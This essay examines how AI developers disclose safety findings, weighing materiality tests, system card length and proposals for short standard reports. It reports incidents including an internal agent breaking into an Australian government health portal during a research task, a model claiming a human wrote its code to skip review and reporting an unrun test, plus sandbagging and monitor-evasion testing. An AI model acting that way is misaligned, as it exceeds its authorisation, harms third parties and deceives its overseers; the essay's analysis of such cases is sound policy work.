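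The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Six cases in six months is few enough that a developer can publish near misses without overwhelming readers. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI chose the right six, because they haven't seen the cases it left out.

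The lawyers have a point about length. Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages long, and Zvi found it hard to get through but thought almost all of it was meaningfully new. A good materiality test can remove trivia, but a company with many serious problems will still have a lot to report.

### Contractor traffic without biological classifiers

Anthropic's eleven-month gap in classifier coverage is a useful case for these tests because the company found no clear case of misuse. The details come from The Next Web. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run its biological classifiers on any traffic from the contractors who talk to its models and rate the answers. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, and most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside firms had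 vetted them, but many of those firms' checks would not have stopped even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly worrying misuse. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk.

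The expected-harm test could put the harm above or below the $1 billion limit, depending on the assumptions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in a million of the 50,000 contractors would try to make a weapon able to kill a million people, and that the model's help would give that person a 1-in-1,000 chance of success. The expected toll is 50,000 × 0.000001 × 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 50 deaths. At $10 million a life, that is $500 million, which is below the limit. If one contractor in 100,000 would try, the expected harm is $5 billion, which is above it. Once the review had found nothing alarming, Anthropic could have justified a much lower figure and kept quiet.

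Under the severity-first test, Anthropic would have had to publish whatever the review found, because the missing safeguard was meant to prevent mass death. The tail test gives the same answer for a better reason. The review was good evidence about those 133 million exchanges, but it couldn't lower the chance that another safeguard was off elsewhere. Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This was plausible, since an outsider had told the company in April that a few contractors had used a flaw to get unauthorised access to its models. For about two weeks, the contractors could reach one of those models, Claude Mythos Preview, without the classifiers that block biological requests.

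Anthropic published its February risk report while the gap was open, and in August it raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". Readers who had relied on the February rating therefore needed to know about the gap, even if no contractor had ever typed anything about viruses. But without published numbers for these labels, nobody outside the company can check whether the change would pass a 50% limit.

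The researcher test also catches the gap, and it helps decide which details to give. The figure of 133 million made the headlines, but a researcher would learn more from knowing that one setting disabled both the blocking and the logging. Engineers at another company can look for the same fault in their own systems, and Anthropic says this is partly why it discloses such failures.

### The Australian Medicare portal

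In OpenAI's case, by contrast, the immediate harm was small and the affected party was outside the company. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it tried a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, then read internal files and settings and created a small test file.

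OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the portal doesn't hold individual private or financial data, and that the non-public material consisted of things like aggregate statistics and file names. The direct harm was therefore slight, and the expected-harm test would probably not have required OpenAI to publish anything.

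The result of the severity-first test depends on how OpenAI describes the event. Described as "an agent read some file names", it is not severe. Described as "an agent that met a barrier broke into a government computer", it involves behaviour that could be catastrophic at a hospital or a power company. A developer that chooses the description has a strong incentive to use the first one.

The tail test depends on what outsiders already knew. By August, when OpenAI found the breach, the attack on Hugging Face had already shown that OpenAI's agents could break into other organisations' systems, so a second break-in was less surprising. But Anthropic's three breaches happened during cybersecurity tests, while this agent was only looking up health spending. Anyone who had assumed that models hack only when given a hacking task would have had to raise their estimate. A competent researcher would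 want to know the task, the missing safeguards and the number of similar cases. OpenAI found this case in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so readers also need to know how many of those runs gave an agent access to outside websites.

The delay is material too. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the breach on 18 June, American time, to the email of 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) says OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August. So OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 30 to tell the agency. The slow detection matters when assessing the risk of catastrophe, because an agent that can go undetected for that long could do far more damage than this one did. Governments can also use the 30-day wait to judge how far they can rely on a developer to warn them voluntarily.

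OpenAI attributed the 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But the hole in the server stayed open while OpenAI investigated, and anyone else could have found it. The company then wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that it "took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". Australian officials added further delays. According to Information Age, Services Australia didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

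The Australian public learned of the breach when Albanese announced it, about two weeks after the email. OpenAI had published its six misalignment reports in between, apparently without mentioning the breach. Tom's Hardware suggests that this omission was by design, because OpenAI puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track". OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of these cases as soon as possible, but Gulf News reports that the slow track has no fixed timetable, while simpler cases have targets of six or 12 business days.

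Developers have a good security reason to withhold the details of a vulnerability until the system's owner has fixed it. But this case was material because an agent on an ordinary research task had entered a government system without permission and nobody had noticed for 54 days. OpenAI could have told the agency in August and published those facts in two sentences once the agency had secured the server.

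## How much developers publish, and what length does to readers

Two sentences would have been enough for the Medicare breach, but developers' main safety documents are much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, one model with two sets of safeguards, has 317 numbered pages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published a month later, has 80.

| Document | Edition | Pages |
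|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 system card | May 2025 | 122 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card | 25 June 2026 | 317 |
| GPT-5.6 system card | 9 July 2026 | 80 |
| Anthropic's risk report | August 2026 | 186 |

Anthropic's card for its newest model was 2.6 times as long as the one from about a year earlier. Counts posted online in July 2026 differed slightly: 319 pages for Fable 5, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Google's Gemini 3. Anthropic revised its card twice in June, which may explain the different count for Fable 5. The Gemini figure is best treated as approximate, and it depends on whether the count includes Google's separate report on dangerous capabilities.

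Anthropic's card is four times as long as OpenAI's, but most of the extra pages cover subjects other than weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic devotes 42 pages to the evaluations its Responsible Scaling Policy requires and 12 to cyber capabilities and safeguards, a total of 54 pages, or 17% of the card. OpenAI's chapter on catastrophic risk takes up about 48 pages, or 60% of its card.

The comparison is rough because the companies divide the material differently. OpenAI's chapter includes tests for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Anthropic puts its sandbagging tests in a 119-page chapter on the model's behaviour, along with tests of whether the model can evade monitoring. If that whole chapter counts, 55% of the Anthropic card is about catastrophic risk. Another 56 pages cover general capabilities, such as reading charts and doing office work, 34 cover the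 model's welfare, and the table of contents takes up seven.

A release can also involve several documents. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, the full card on 9 July and a supplement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), on 6 August. After that, "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant a new version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations but the July version in Codex, the company's coding tool, so customers had to work out which document described the model they were using. Anthropic's cards explain how a new model changes the analysis in the latest risk report, so a careful reader needs both.

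Assuming 300 words a page and a reading speed of 240 words a minute, the Fable 5 card would take over six and a half hours to read and the GPT-5.6 card an hour and 40 minutes. Charts would shorten these times, but a reader who had to look up the methods would need far longer.

### What the surveys count

Many developers publish very little about safety. The Indian Express reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine of the 31 had results at or before launch, so a customer choosing one of the other 22 on its first day had no published safety result to consult.

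SemiAnalysis searched the model cards, release notes and technical reports of 741 product models and 116 research models, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). It counted figures and substantive findings on matters such as harmful output, privacy, resistance to jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities, but not general statements that a company tests its models. DeepSeek, for example, says publicly that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but a reader can't use that statement to judge any particular model.

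The percentage also depends on how companies package their models, because SemiAnalysis did not extend a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. If a company tests the largest of eight sizes and publishes the result, it scores one out of eight, while a company that releases only one size scores 100% for the same work. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies on safety. The percentage also gives an obscure research model the same weight as a flagship, and it leaves out tests that companies ran privately.

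SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This is more worrying than the 3.6%, because differences in packaging can't explain it. But SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, so the study doesn't measure the gap between the two countries.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a Stanford-led annual survey, has a wider scope. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives a mean score of 41 for 13 companies, 17 points lower than the year before.

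That fall doesn't prove that companies became more secretive, because the researchers had also added new indicators, made several old ones stricter, and scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. Seven companies submitted reports on their own models, while the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). A company that fills in its own report can supply facts that an outsider would miss.

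IBM scored highest, with 95, for Granite 3.3, a model well behind the frontier. That score is useful to a customer worried about training data, but a legislator worried about biological weapons would learn little from it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. The range of scores, from 95 to well below the mean of 41, fits that explanation.

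The third survey, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), was published in July and relies on expert judgment. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, only one of which was information sharing. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, scoring 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

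Reviewers can notice things that a checklist would miss. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), they complained that companies neglected important risks and used "external" reviewers who were not truly independent. They also praised Chinese companies for practices that domestic law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents, which SemiAnalysis's count would not include.

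But the grades combine what a company does, what it publishes and how willing it is to answer questions. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* notes that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not respond to the institute's survey. Reviewers therefore had less evidence about them. Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit companies that let anyone download and modify their models. Failing to answer is a fair reason to lose marks for transparency, though it is weak evidence about what happens inside the company.

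SemiAnalysis and the Stanford researchers give credit for a fact wherever it appears, so a company that puts a worrying result on page 207 gets as much credit as one that puts it on page 1. Annual reports, which have been long for decades, can help show whether placement matters.

### What happened when annual reports grew

In *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (2017), Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence studied the annual reports that American companies filed between 1996 and 2013. The median length roughly doubled, from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. They sorted the text into 150 topics, using a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together. Three topics accounted for virtually all the growth: the fair value of assets, internal controls and risk factors. New rules explained most of the increase. The reports also became more repetitive and less specific, with more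 boilerplate.

SB 53 requires very little, so Anthropic wrote most of its 317-page system card by choice. The study is therefore more useful as a warning to California's legislators than as an explanation of why system cards are long. Companies responded to rules about risk factors, the part of an annual report closest to a safety document, by writing longer and more standardised text. If the state prescribes more topics for system cards, company lawyers may do the same.

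Length could also be a way to hide bad news. In *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, Li (2008) measured tens of thousands of annual reports by length and by the Fog index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A text with 25 words per sentence and 20% long words has a Fog score of 18. Companies with lower earnings tended to file longer reports with higher Fog scores. Among profitable companies, those with more readable reports had more persistent earnings.

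This is a correlation, and Bloomfield (2008) pointed out in a published discussion of the paper that it could have an innocent explanation, since bad news may take more explaining. In *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (2014), Loughran and McDonald criticized the Fog index for treating words like "company" and "management" as difficult, although every investor knows them. In a system card, "evaluation" and "capability" would raise the score in the same way.

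The innocent explanation is even more plausible for AI. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A developer ought to write more when its judgment is less clear, so the length of a system card isn't evidence of either concealment or candour.

### Changes that readers miss

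Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, tested whether investors notice when a company rewrites its report. They compared each American annual and quarterly filing from 1995 to 2014 with the same company's filing a year earlier. They then calculated the return from buying shares in the companies that had changed their wording least and betting against those that had changed it most. This strategy would have earned roughly 0.3 to 0.6% a month after adjusting for common sources of risk, and up to 1.88% a month when it used changes in the risk factors section.

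Share prices barely moved when the companies filed the rewritten reports, but fell over the following months as the problems became news. Anyone could have compared the new public reports with the old ones, but too few investors did. Readers can therefore miss information even when it has been published.

This finding carries over best because it depends on readers' limited attention, which isn't peculiar to finance. The Fable 5 card provides a small example. When Anthropic published it on 9 June, the executive summary described the risk from misalignment as "low", while the detailed section said "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary 16 days later. Its August risk report then raised the risk to "low", and its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 repeated that change. Someone who had read only the original summary in June would have seen "low" again in the later card and missed the increase.

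But there are far fewer frontier models than listed companies, and specialists watch them closely, so they will probably notice a changed headline rating. Changes in method are easier to miss. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI merges two categories of harmful content, renames another, and warns that earlier scores outside its table are generally not comparable with the new ones. A reader who only compared the scores in two cards could mistake a change in grading for an improvement in safety.

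OpenAI also uses past conversations to forecast how often a new model will break its content rules. It had published such forecasts for GPT-5.5, but by the time it knew how GPT-5.5 had behaved, it had changed its method too much to check them fairly. Unlike the mismatch in Anthropic's summary, this change was deliberate and disclosed, but without a fair check, readers cannot tell how far to trust the forecasts.

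### A shorter document and the same choices

*How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2011) tested whether replacing a long document with a summary helps readers. American regulators had begun to let investment funds give customers a short summary prospectus in place of the long statutory one. The researchers asked 186 administrative staff at Harvard to choose one portfolio of share funds and one of bond funds, and paid them according to the funds' later returns. Some got only the long prospectuses, while others got summaries.

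People with summaries decided faster than people without them but chose much the same investments. Both groups also paid avoidable sales charges, even when they would hold the funds for only a month and had almost no chance of earning the charge back. The summaries stated these charges clearly, so length was not the problem. Many people seem not to have understood the charges or to have thought them unimportant.

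Saving readers time is worthwhile, and a summary would save more of it when the full document takes a working day to read. But a parent who sees "misalignment risk: low" in a one-page summary may be no better at using that fact than the Harvard staff were at using a sales charge. The study is less informative about legislators and corporate customers, who have more training and staff to advise them. It also tested existing legal documents, and a summary that told readers what to do with each fact might have worked better.

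### Facts that nobody asked for

Long documents do contain useful facts that no law or template would have required. In six pages of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic describes five failures by the model during internal work. In one, Claude tried to claim that a human had written its code, which would have let the code skip a second review. In another, it reported a security problem based on a test it hadn't run. The four summaries required by SB 53 would not have had to include either example, but both help a researcher judge how far to trust a model with unsupervised work.

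Summaries also leave out facts that matter to only some readers. OpenAI opens its GPT-5.6 card with the six most important things to know, and none of them concerns gore. Later tables show that on deliberately difficult prompts, GPT-5.5 avoided forbidden gory content 80% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the new models, avoided it 58.5% of the time. OpenAI tested the models without their outer safeguards, and it adds protections for users it thinks are under 18, so results in ordinary use should be better. But a company building an app for teenagers would want Luna's score more than most of the six points in the summary.

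The details also let outsiders check the summary. Anthropic's mistake about "low" and "very low" was visible because the full analysis was in the same document. If Anthropic had published only the summary, the wrong rating might have stood until someone inside the company noticed.

### The people who read on others' behalf

Publishing a report helps only if someone reads it, and few people read long reports themselves. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, Loughran and McDonald (2017) counted requests for annual reports in the US regulator's server logs from 2003 to 2012. After filtering out automated downloads, they found that investors requested the average company's report only about 28 times immediately after filing. Investors can get reports elsewhere, so the actual readership was larger, but most shareholders evidently relied on analysts, journalists or the share price.

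System cards have similar intermediaries, who can be very quick. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5, someone posted the card to the discussion site Hacker News in a thread titled *System Card*. Within an hour, a reader had quoted a passage about measures that made the model less effective at helping people develop rival frontier models. Anthropic had written that, unlike the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user", so a customer could have received worse answers without knowing why.

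Two days later, Anthropic changed the measure so that such requests go to an older Opus model, in the same way as requests that trigger its other safeguards. The card's changelog gives no reason, so the criticism may or may not have caused the change. Either way, a disclosure that the law did not clearly require reached the people it affected because a stranger read the document and copied out a paragraph. (The passage was in the introduction. One in the middle of the behaviour chapter might have taken longer to find.)

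Other intermediaries work more slowly. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, published on Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi condensed a card of more than 200 pages into about 4,500 words, concentrating on what had changed since earlier models. *Lazy Prices* found that most investors failed to make that kind of comparison. METR goes further by checking the argument itself, as it did with Anthropic's section on automated research.

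This arrangement works well for the best-known models, but it has weaknesses. Intermediaries choose what to pass on, and they spread striking numbers more widely than useful ones, as happened with the 133 million contractor exchanges. Zvi's digest still assumes some familiarity with system cards, and he suggests that confused readers ask Fable, Opus or Sol, which means asking Anthropic's or OpenAI's own model to explain a document about its safety. An AI assistant can find a passage in 317 pages in seconds, but readers deciding whether to trust a model shouldn't have to rely on its explanation of what the passage means.

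Intermediaries also have limited time and tend to spend it on the leading models. A school choosing a cheap model from a smaller developer may find no digest, no independent review and no discussion thread. The school will then have to read a long document without help, or may have nobody to point out what a short one leaves out.

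## Dividing detail between a short standard report and a long technical document

A developer should write two safety documents, because no single document works well both for a school with nobody to summarize a system card for it and for a researcher who doubts the developer's conclusion. The *short standard report* should help readers like the school decide whether to use the model and compare its risks with those of last year's model or a competitor's. The *technical document* should give the methods, full results and reasoning, so that an expert can check the developer's conclusion and, where the details are safe to publish, repeat the tests.

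Several organisations suggested a similar split between short and long documents to NTIA before its 2024 report. One wanted "two separate communications systems", a full account and a thoughtful summary. BigScience had already done roughly this for its open language model BLOOMZ, publishing a concise card on the model's uses, limitations and training, a separate card on the training data, and a paper on the method.

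A long document can still lack technical detail. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, its hardware, its training method or how the company built the training data, so an expert couldn't repeat the work from the report.

### Existing short forms

According to NTIA, the original model card has headings for intended uses, results by group, training and test data, and ethical considerations. Someone choosing a face detector can work from those headings, but they don't include a conclusion about catastrophic risk or a comparison with the previous model. Mitchell and colleagues designed the card with narrower software in mind.

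The shortest proposal comes from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups. Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, suggests that developers of base models publish a fact sheet, which could include:

- the date at which the training data ends
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the location of the company's headquarters
- links to the terms of service
- results on objective, standardised benchmarks

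Developers would publish a sheet with each new base model and correct it if they learned of a material change. A startup that only fine-tunes another company's model would not have to provide the same information. SB 53 already requires the release date and the languages. Customers could also learn from the sheet where a model comes from, but only the benchmark results could help them much in judging its safety. Perault would limit these to tests so well established that they are neither controversial nor burdensome, which probably excludes most tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon.

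Perault and NTIA both mention a "nutrition label" for AI designed by the software company Twilio. Food labels work partly because a gram of sugar is the same in every product. AI risk has no equivalent unit, so a label as small as a food label would have to omit risk or reduce it to a word like "low".

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much fuller form, with 100 indicators that every developer would report periodically. It is modeled on the reports that social media companies publish about takedowns and government requests. At their best, those reports put everything in one place, under predictable sections, with enough context for an outsider to understand it. But the companies chose what to include, measured it in different ways and often didn't explain their calculations. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want outsiders to specify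 the contents, all developers to use the same indicators, and each developer to state its methods. A hundred indicators are too many for a parent with ten minutes to read, but the same design principles would suit a shorter form.

Anthropic publishes online summaries of its system cards and also opens each card with an executive summary. The executive summaries for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks apart, begin with the same headings in the same order, which makes them easy to compare. OpenAI publishes its system cards on its Deployment Safety Hub website. A recent card there has a separate page for each section, so a critic can link directly to the disputed passage, but a customer comparing two models still has to find the matching sections.

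### The card for OpenAI's child-safety classifier

That card, published in November 2026, covers a classifier that estimates whether an uncatalogued image shows child sexual abuse. OpenAI (2026) organized the card under 22 headings, including definitions, performance by demographic group, evaluation in live use, intended uses and known limitations.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. For every 1,000 abusive images in each group, a platform would miss about 387 tagged as Black and 97 to 155 in each of the others. A platform that knows this can lower the score at which it sends an image to a human reviewer, or add a second detection tool. The test images may not resemble what a particular platform receives, and US racial categories are a crude guide to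 how people look. Even so, other makers of these classifiers don't publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their products do better.

OpenAI's announcement featured different figures. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports the company's claim that reviewers would have 48% fewer images to check while finding about as many abusive ones as with its existing system. OpenAI also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This nearly follows from the first figure, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52 instead of 100 raises their share by a factor of 1.92. A platform can't work out from either figure how many abusive images both systems miss, so it needs the detection rates in the card.

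OpenAI also explains in the card why *precision*, the share of flagged images that really are abusive, can differ greatly between a test set and real traffic. To use invented figures, suppose a classifier catches 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a test set with 1,000 of each, it flags 850 abusive images and one harmless one, so its precision is 99.9%. On a platform where one image in 10,000 is abusive, a million uploads include 100 abusive images. The classifier catches 85 of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision is about 8%.

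When OpenAI tested its classifier on production images, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the alerts as new abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. A platform where such images are rarer should expect a lower percentage of confirmed alerts and plan its staffing accordingly.

ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) praises OpenAI for also listing what it had not tested, such as video. ROOST, which makes free moderation software, was OpenAI's launch partner and so had a reason to praise it, but a platform that hosts video clearly needs to know that video was not tested.

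The classifier performs one task, and its users face a handful of known decisions. A general-purpose model can write code, give medical advice and plan an experiment, so a short report on it has to leave out almost everything, and its developer needs firmer rules about what to keep.

### What belongs in the short report

For each kind of catastrophic risk, the developer should give its conclusion, its confidence in that conclusion, what has changed since the last report, any relevant incidents, and what it didn't test.

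A summary can easily leave out how confident a developer is in its judgments. In its summary for Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Three weeks later, in its summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reached the same conclusion and gave a good reason: the new model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier one below the threshold. But it didn't say how confident it was, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic had become more certain or had just left out its uncertainty.

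Changes to the threshold itself also belong in the short report. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi noticed that Anthropic had rewritten its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold had covered models that could significantly help people who wanted to make one, but after the change it covered only models that could stand in for scarce human expertise. In its policy, Anthropic called this a revision, but in the system card it called it a clarification. Zvi argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach. A reader who saw "below the threshold" in two successive cards could easily have assumed that the threshold hadn't changed.

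Incidents can affect a conclusion as much as tests do. They were the reason for Anthropic's higher misalignment rating, which capability scores alone would not have explained. Incidents also often happen in conditions that the developer didn't foresee when it chose how to test.

If a report doesn't mention a danger, readers may assume that the developer looked for it and found nothing. Zvi reports that Anthropic skipped much of the manual testing for Opus 4.8 because its stronger Mythos model had already been through it. That was a defensible way to save time, but a customer shouldn't have to search a 244-page card to learn about it. ROOST's software, Coop, exposes such gaps by displaying a default model card for every outside detection tool. If the tool's maker discloses nothing, users see a page of empty fields.

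### How the two documents should fit together

The short report should include all material bad news. Anthropic did this for one result in the Opus 5.5 summary, where it stated that the model, acting as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. A developer allowed to report such results only deep in the technical document would have an incentive to do so. But a new model may do slightly worse than its predecessor on dozens of minor tests, and listing them all would make the short report long. The developer should describe each material setback and count the others in one line, such as "23 other scores fell; see Appendix C".

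Each claim in the short report should also point to its evidence. This is easy to do with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which numbers the claims in its argument about misalignment. Claim 3 is that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four narrower claims, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It rates such misalignment as "unlikely" on two of these grounds and only "somewhat unlikely" on the other two.

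Four weaker arguments can justify a stronger conclusion if they are independent. If each cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three, all four would cut them by a factor of 81. But if the same flaw could undermine all four, the combined effect might be little more than a factor of three. Someone who read only "very unlikely" would not know to ask whether the arguments were independent. With a pointer to Claim 3, an expert could find the four arguments in seconds.

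Figures need pointers to their definitions for the same reason. In its card for the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI reports how well two filters work, one on the user's prompt and one on the finished image. A parent needs only the combined rate, the share of forbidden images that at least one filter caught, but an engineer deciding whether to keep both filters needs to know how much the prompt filter adds. Both can learn from the technical document that an automated grader decided which images were forbidden, by a consensus of ten judgments, so any forbidden image the grader overlooked doesn't count as a miss.

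Readers of either document should come away with about the same view of the risk. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi condensed a 232-page card, added points he thought Anthropic should have put in its own summary, and complained that it had summarised its findings on the model's welfare badly. That is one critic's opinion, but a developer could test its summaries by giving the short report to some outside experts and the technical document to others, then asking both groups to estimate the risk. If the first group's estimates were much lower, the short report would be misleading even if every sentence in it were true.

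### A biological-risk claim in both documents

The table shows how a developer might divide one claim. All the figures are invented.

| Entry | Short report | Technical document |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | About a 1-in-5,000 chance per year that the model contributes to a biological attack killing more than 50 people | The routes to an attack; a 20% weight on a chance of 1 in 1,000 and 80% on 1 in 100,000; the reasons for these weights |
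| Confidence | Low: staff estimates ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Each estimate with its reasoning, including dissenting views |
| Change | Up from about 1 in 9,000 for the last model | The earlier weights, 10% and 90%, and the evidence that changed them |
| Main evidence | 12 of 30 novices using the model completed a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task, against 6 of 30 with only the internet: a gain of 20 points (95% interval: −3 to 43) | How the developer recruited the novices, what they had to do, the time limit, the scoring, the analysis plan and the individual results |
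| Safeguards | Filters missed 12 of 1,000 dangerous test requests (95% interval: 0.6–2.1%) | How testers wrote the requests, and results by type of attack; the most dangerous details go to a government institute |
| Incidents | Filters were off for one customer for nine days; a review found no misuse | The cause, a timeline, the number of conversations, the review method and the repair |
| Not tested | Teams working for several months; languages other than English | The reasons, and dates for any planned tests |
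| What would have changed the decision | A gain of 30 points or more would have delayed the release | How and when the developer chose 30 points |

The short version would take up about half a page, so a developer could cover four kinds of threat in two pages.

The estimate is the weighted average of the two possibilities, 0.2 ÷ 1,000 + 0.8 ÷ 100,000 = 0.000208, or about 1 in 4,800. The earlier weights gave 0.000109, or about 1 in 9,200. The range of staff estimates has not changed, so readers who saw only the range would miss the increase.

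The developer could also mislead readers about the trial by writing, "A trial found no statistically significant benefit to novices." This is true because the interval includes zero. But novices with the model succeeded twice as often as those without it, and the interval also includes the 30-point gain that would have delayed the release. The trial was too small to rule out either possibility. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would have been about 11 to 29 points, which would show that the model helps but exclude a gain of 30. An expert reading the full results would call the actual trial inconclusive, and a parent reading the short report should be able to see that too.

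### The case for fixed headings and measures

Developers could follow all these rules and still use different headings and units. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) ran into this problem in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* when they tried to fit the most useful facts about each new model onto something the size of a Pokémon card. They collected 22 model and system cards, and the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Some developers reported dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful. Even developers that used the same benchmark might have run different parts of it or allowed the model different amounts of reasoning time.

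In social media, a fixed measure has revealed gaps in moderation staffing. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report their moderation staff by language. Bommasani and colleagues recount that X's first report under the Act showed over 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English and at most two for each of several others, including Polish, Italian and Dutch. A company choosing its own figures could have published only the total and looked well staffed.

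Common headings would also expose omissions. If every developer had to fill in the same entry, readers could at least see when one left it blank and ask about it.

Voluntary reporting can also decline over time. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published transparency reports, but new voluntary reporting by the major platforms has since fallen steeply, according to Bommasani and colleagues. A company that chooses its own headings can easily drop them when the answers become embarrassing.

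### The case against them

Fixed headings encourage boilerplate, as the growth of American annual reports suggests. System cards already contain boilerplate that no law requires. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi skips the system card's introduction because, as usual, it hasn't changed. A developer that had to fill in a "limitations" section for every release might write one careful paragraph and reuse it for years.

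Developers may also tune their models to whatever the report measures. For example, a company may want a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge. It could remove the topics on the test from the training data but leave in equally dangerous ones, which would lower the score much more than the danger.

The most practical objection is that a good test may become obsolete within months. Campsie and colleagues point out that when scores cluster near the maximum, readers learn little from a higher one, but switching to a harder test makes it difficult to compare new models with earlier ones. Zvi complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are "fully saturated" and that the company now relies on impressions instead.

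Perault's main objection is constitutional. US courts generally let the government compel commercial disclosures if they are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court struck down a California requirement that companies assess and report their products' risks to children, partly because it forced them to give opinions. The court applied this reasoning even to reports that only the government would see. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a law that made social media companies report on their moderation policies twice a year. Perault concludes that a duty to predict harms from AI would probably fail too.

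His firm's investments give it an interest in lighter rules, but the argument is still a problem for the first entry in the table, because an estimate of a 1-in-5,000 chance of an attack is an opinion on a disputed subject. Most of the other entries are facts, such as how many novices completed the task and how long the filters were off. A legislature worried about the courts could require those facts and leave the overall estimate voluntary. Large customers could still ask for the estimate before signing a contract.

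Perault also warns that compliance costs would hurt startups most, because they have few lawyers and must avoid errors that carry penalties. But a startup that couldn't afford a test could skip it and list it under "not tested".

### Fixed headings with changeable tests

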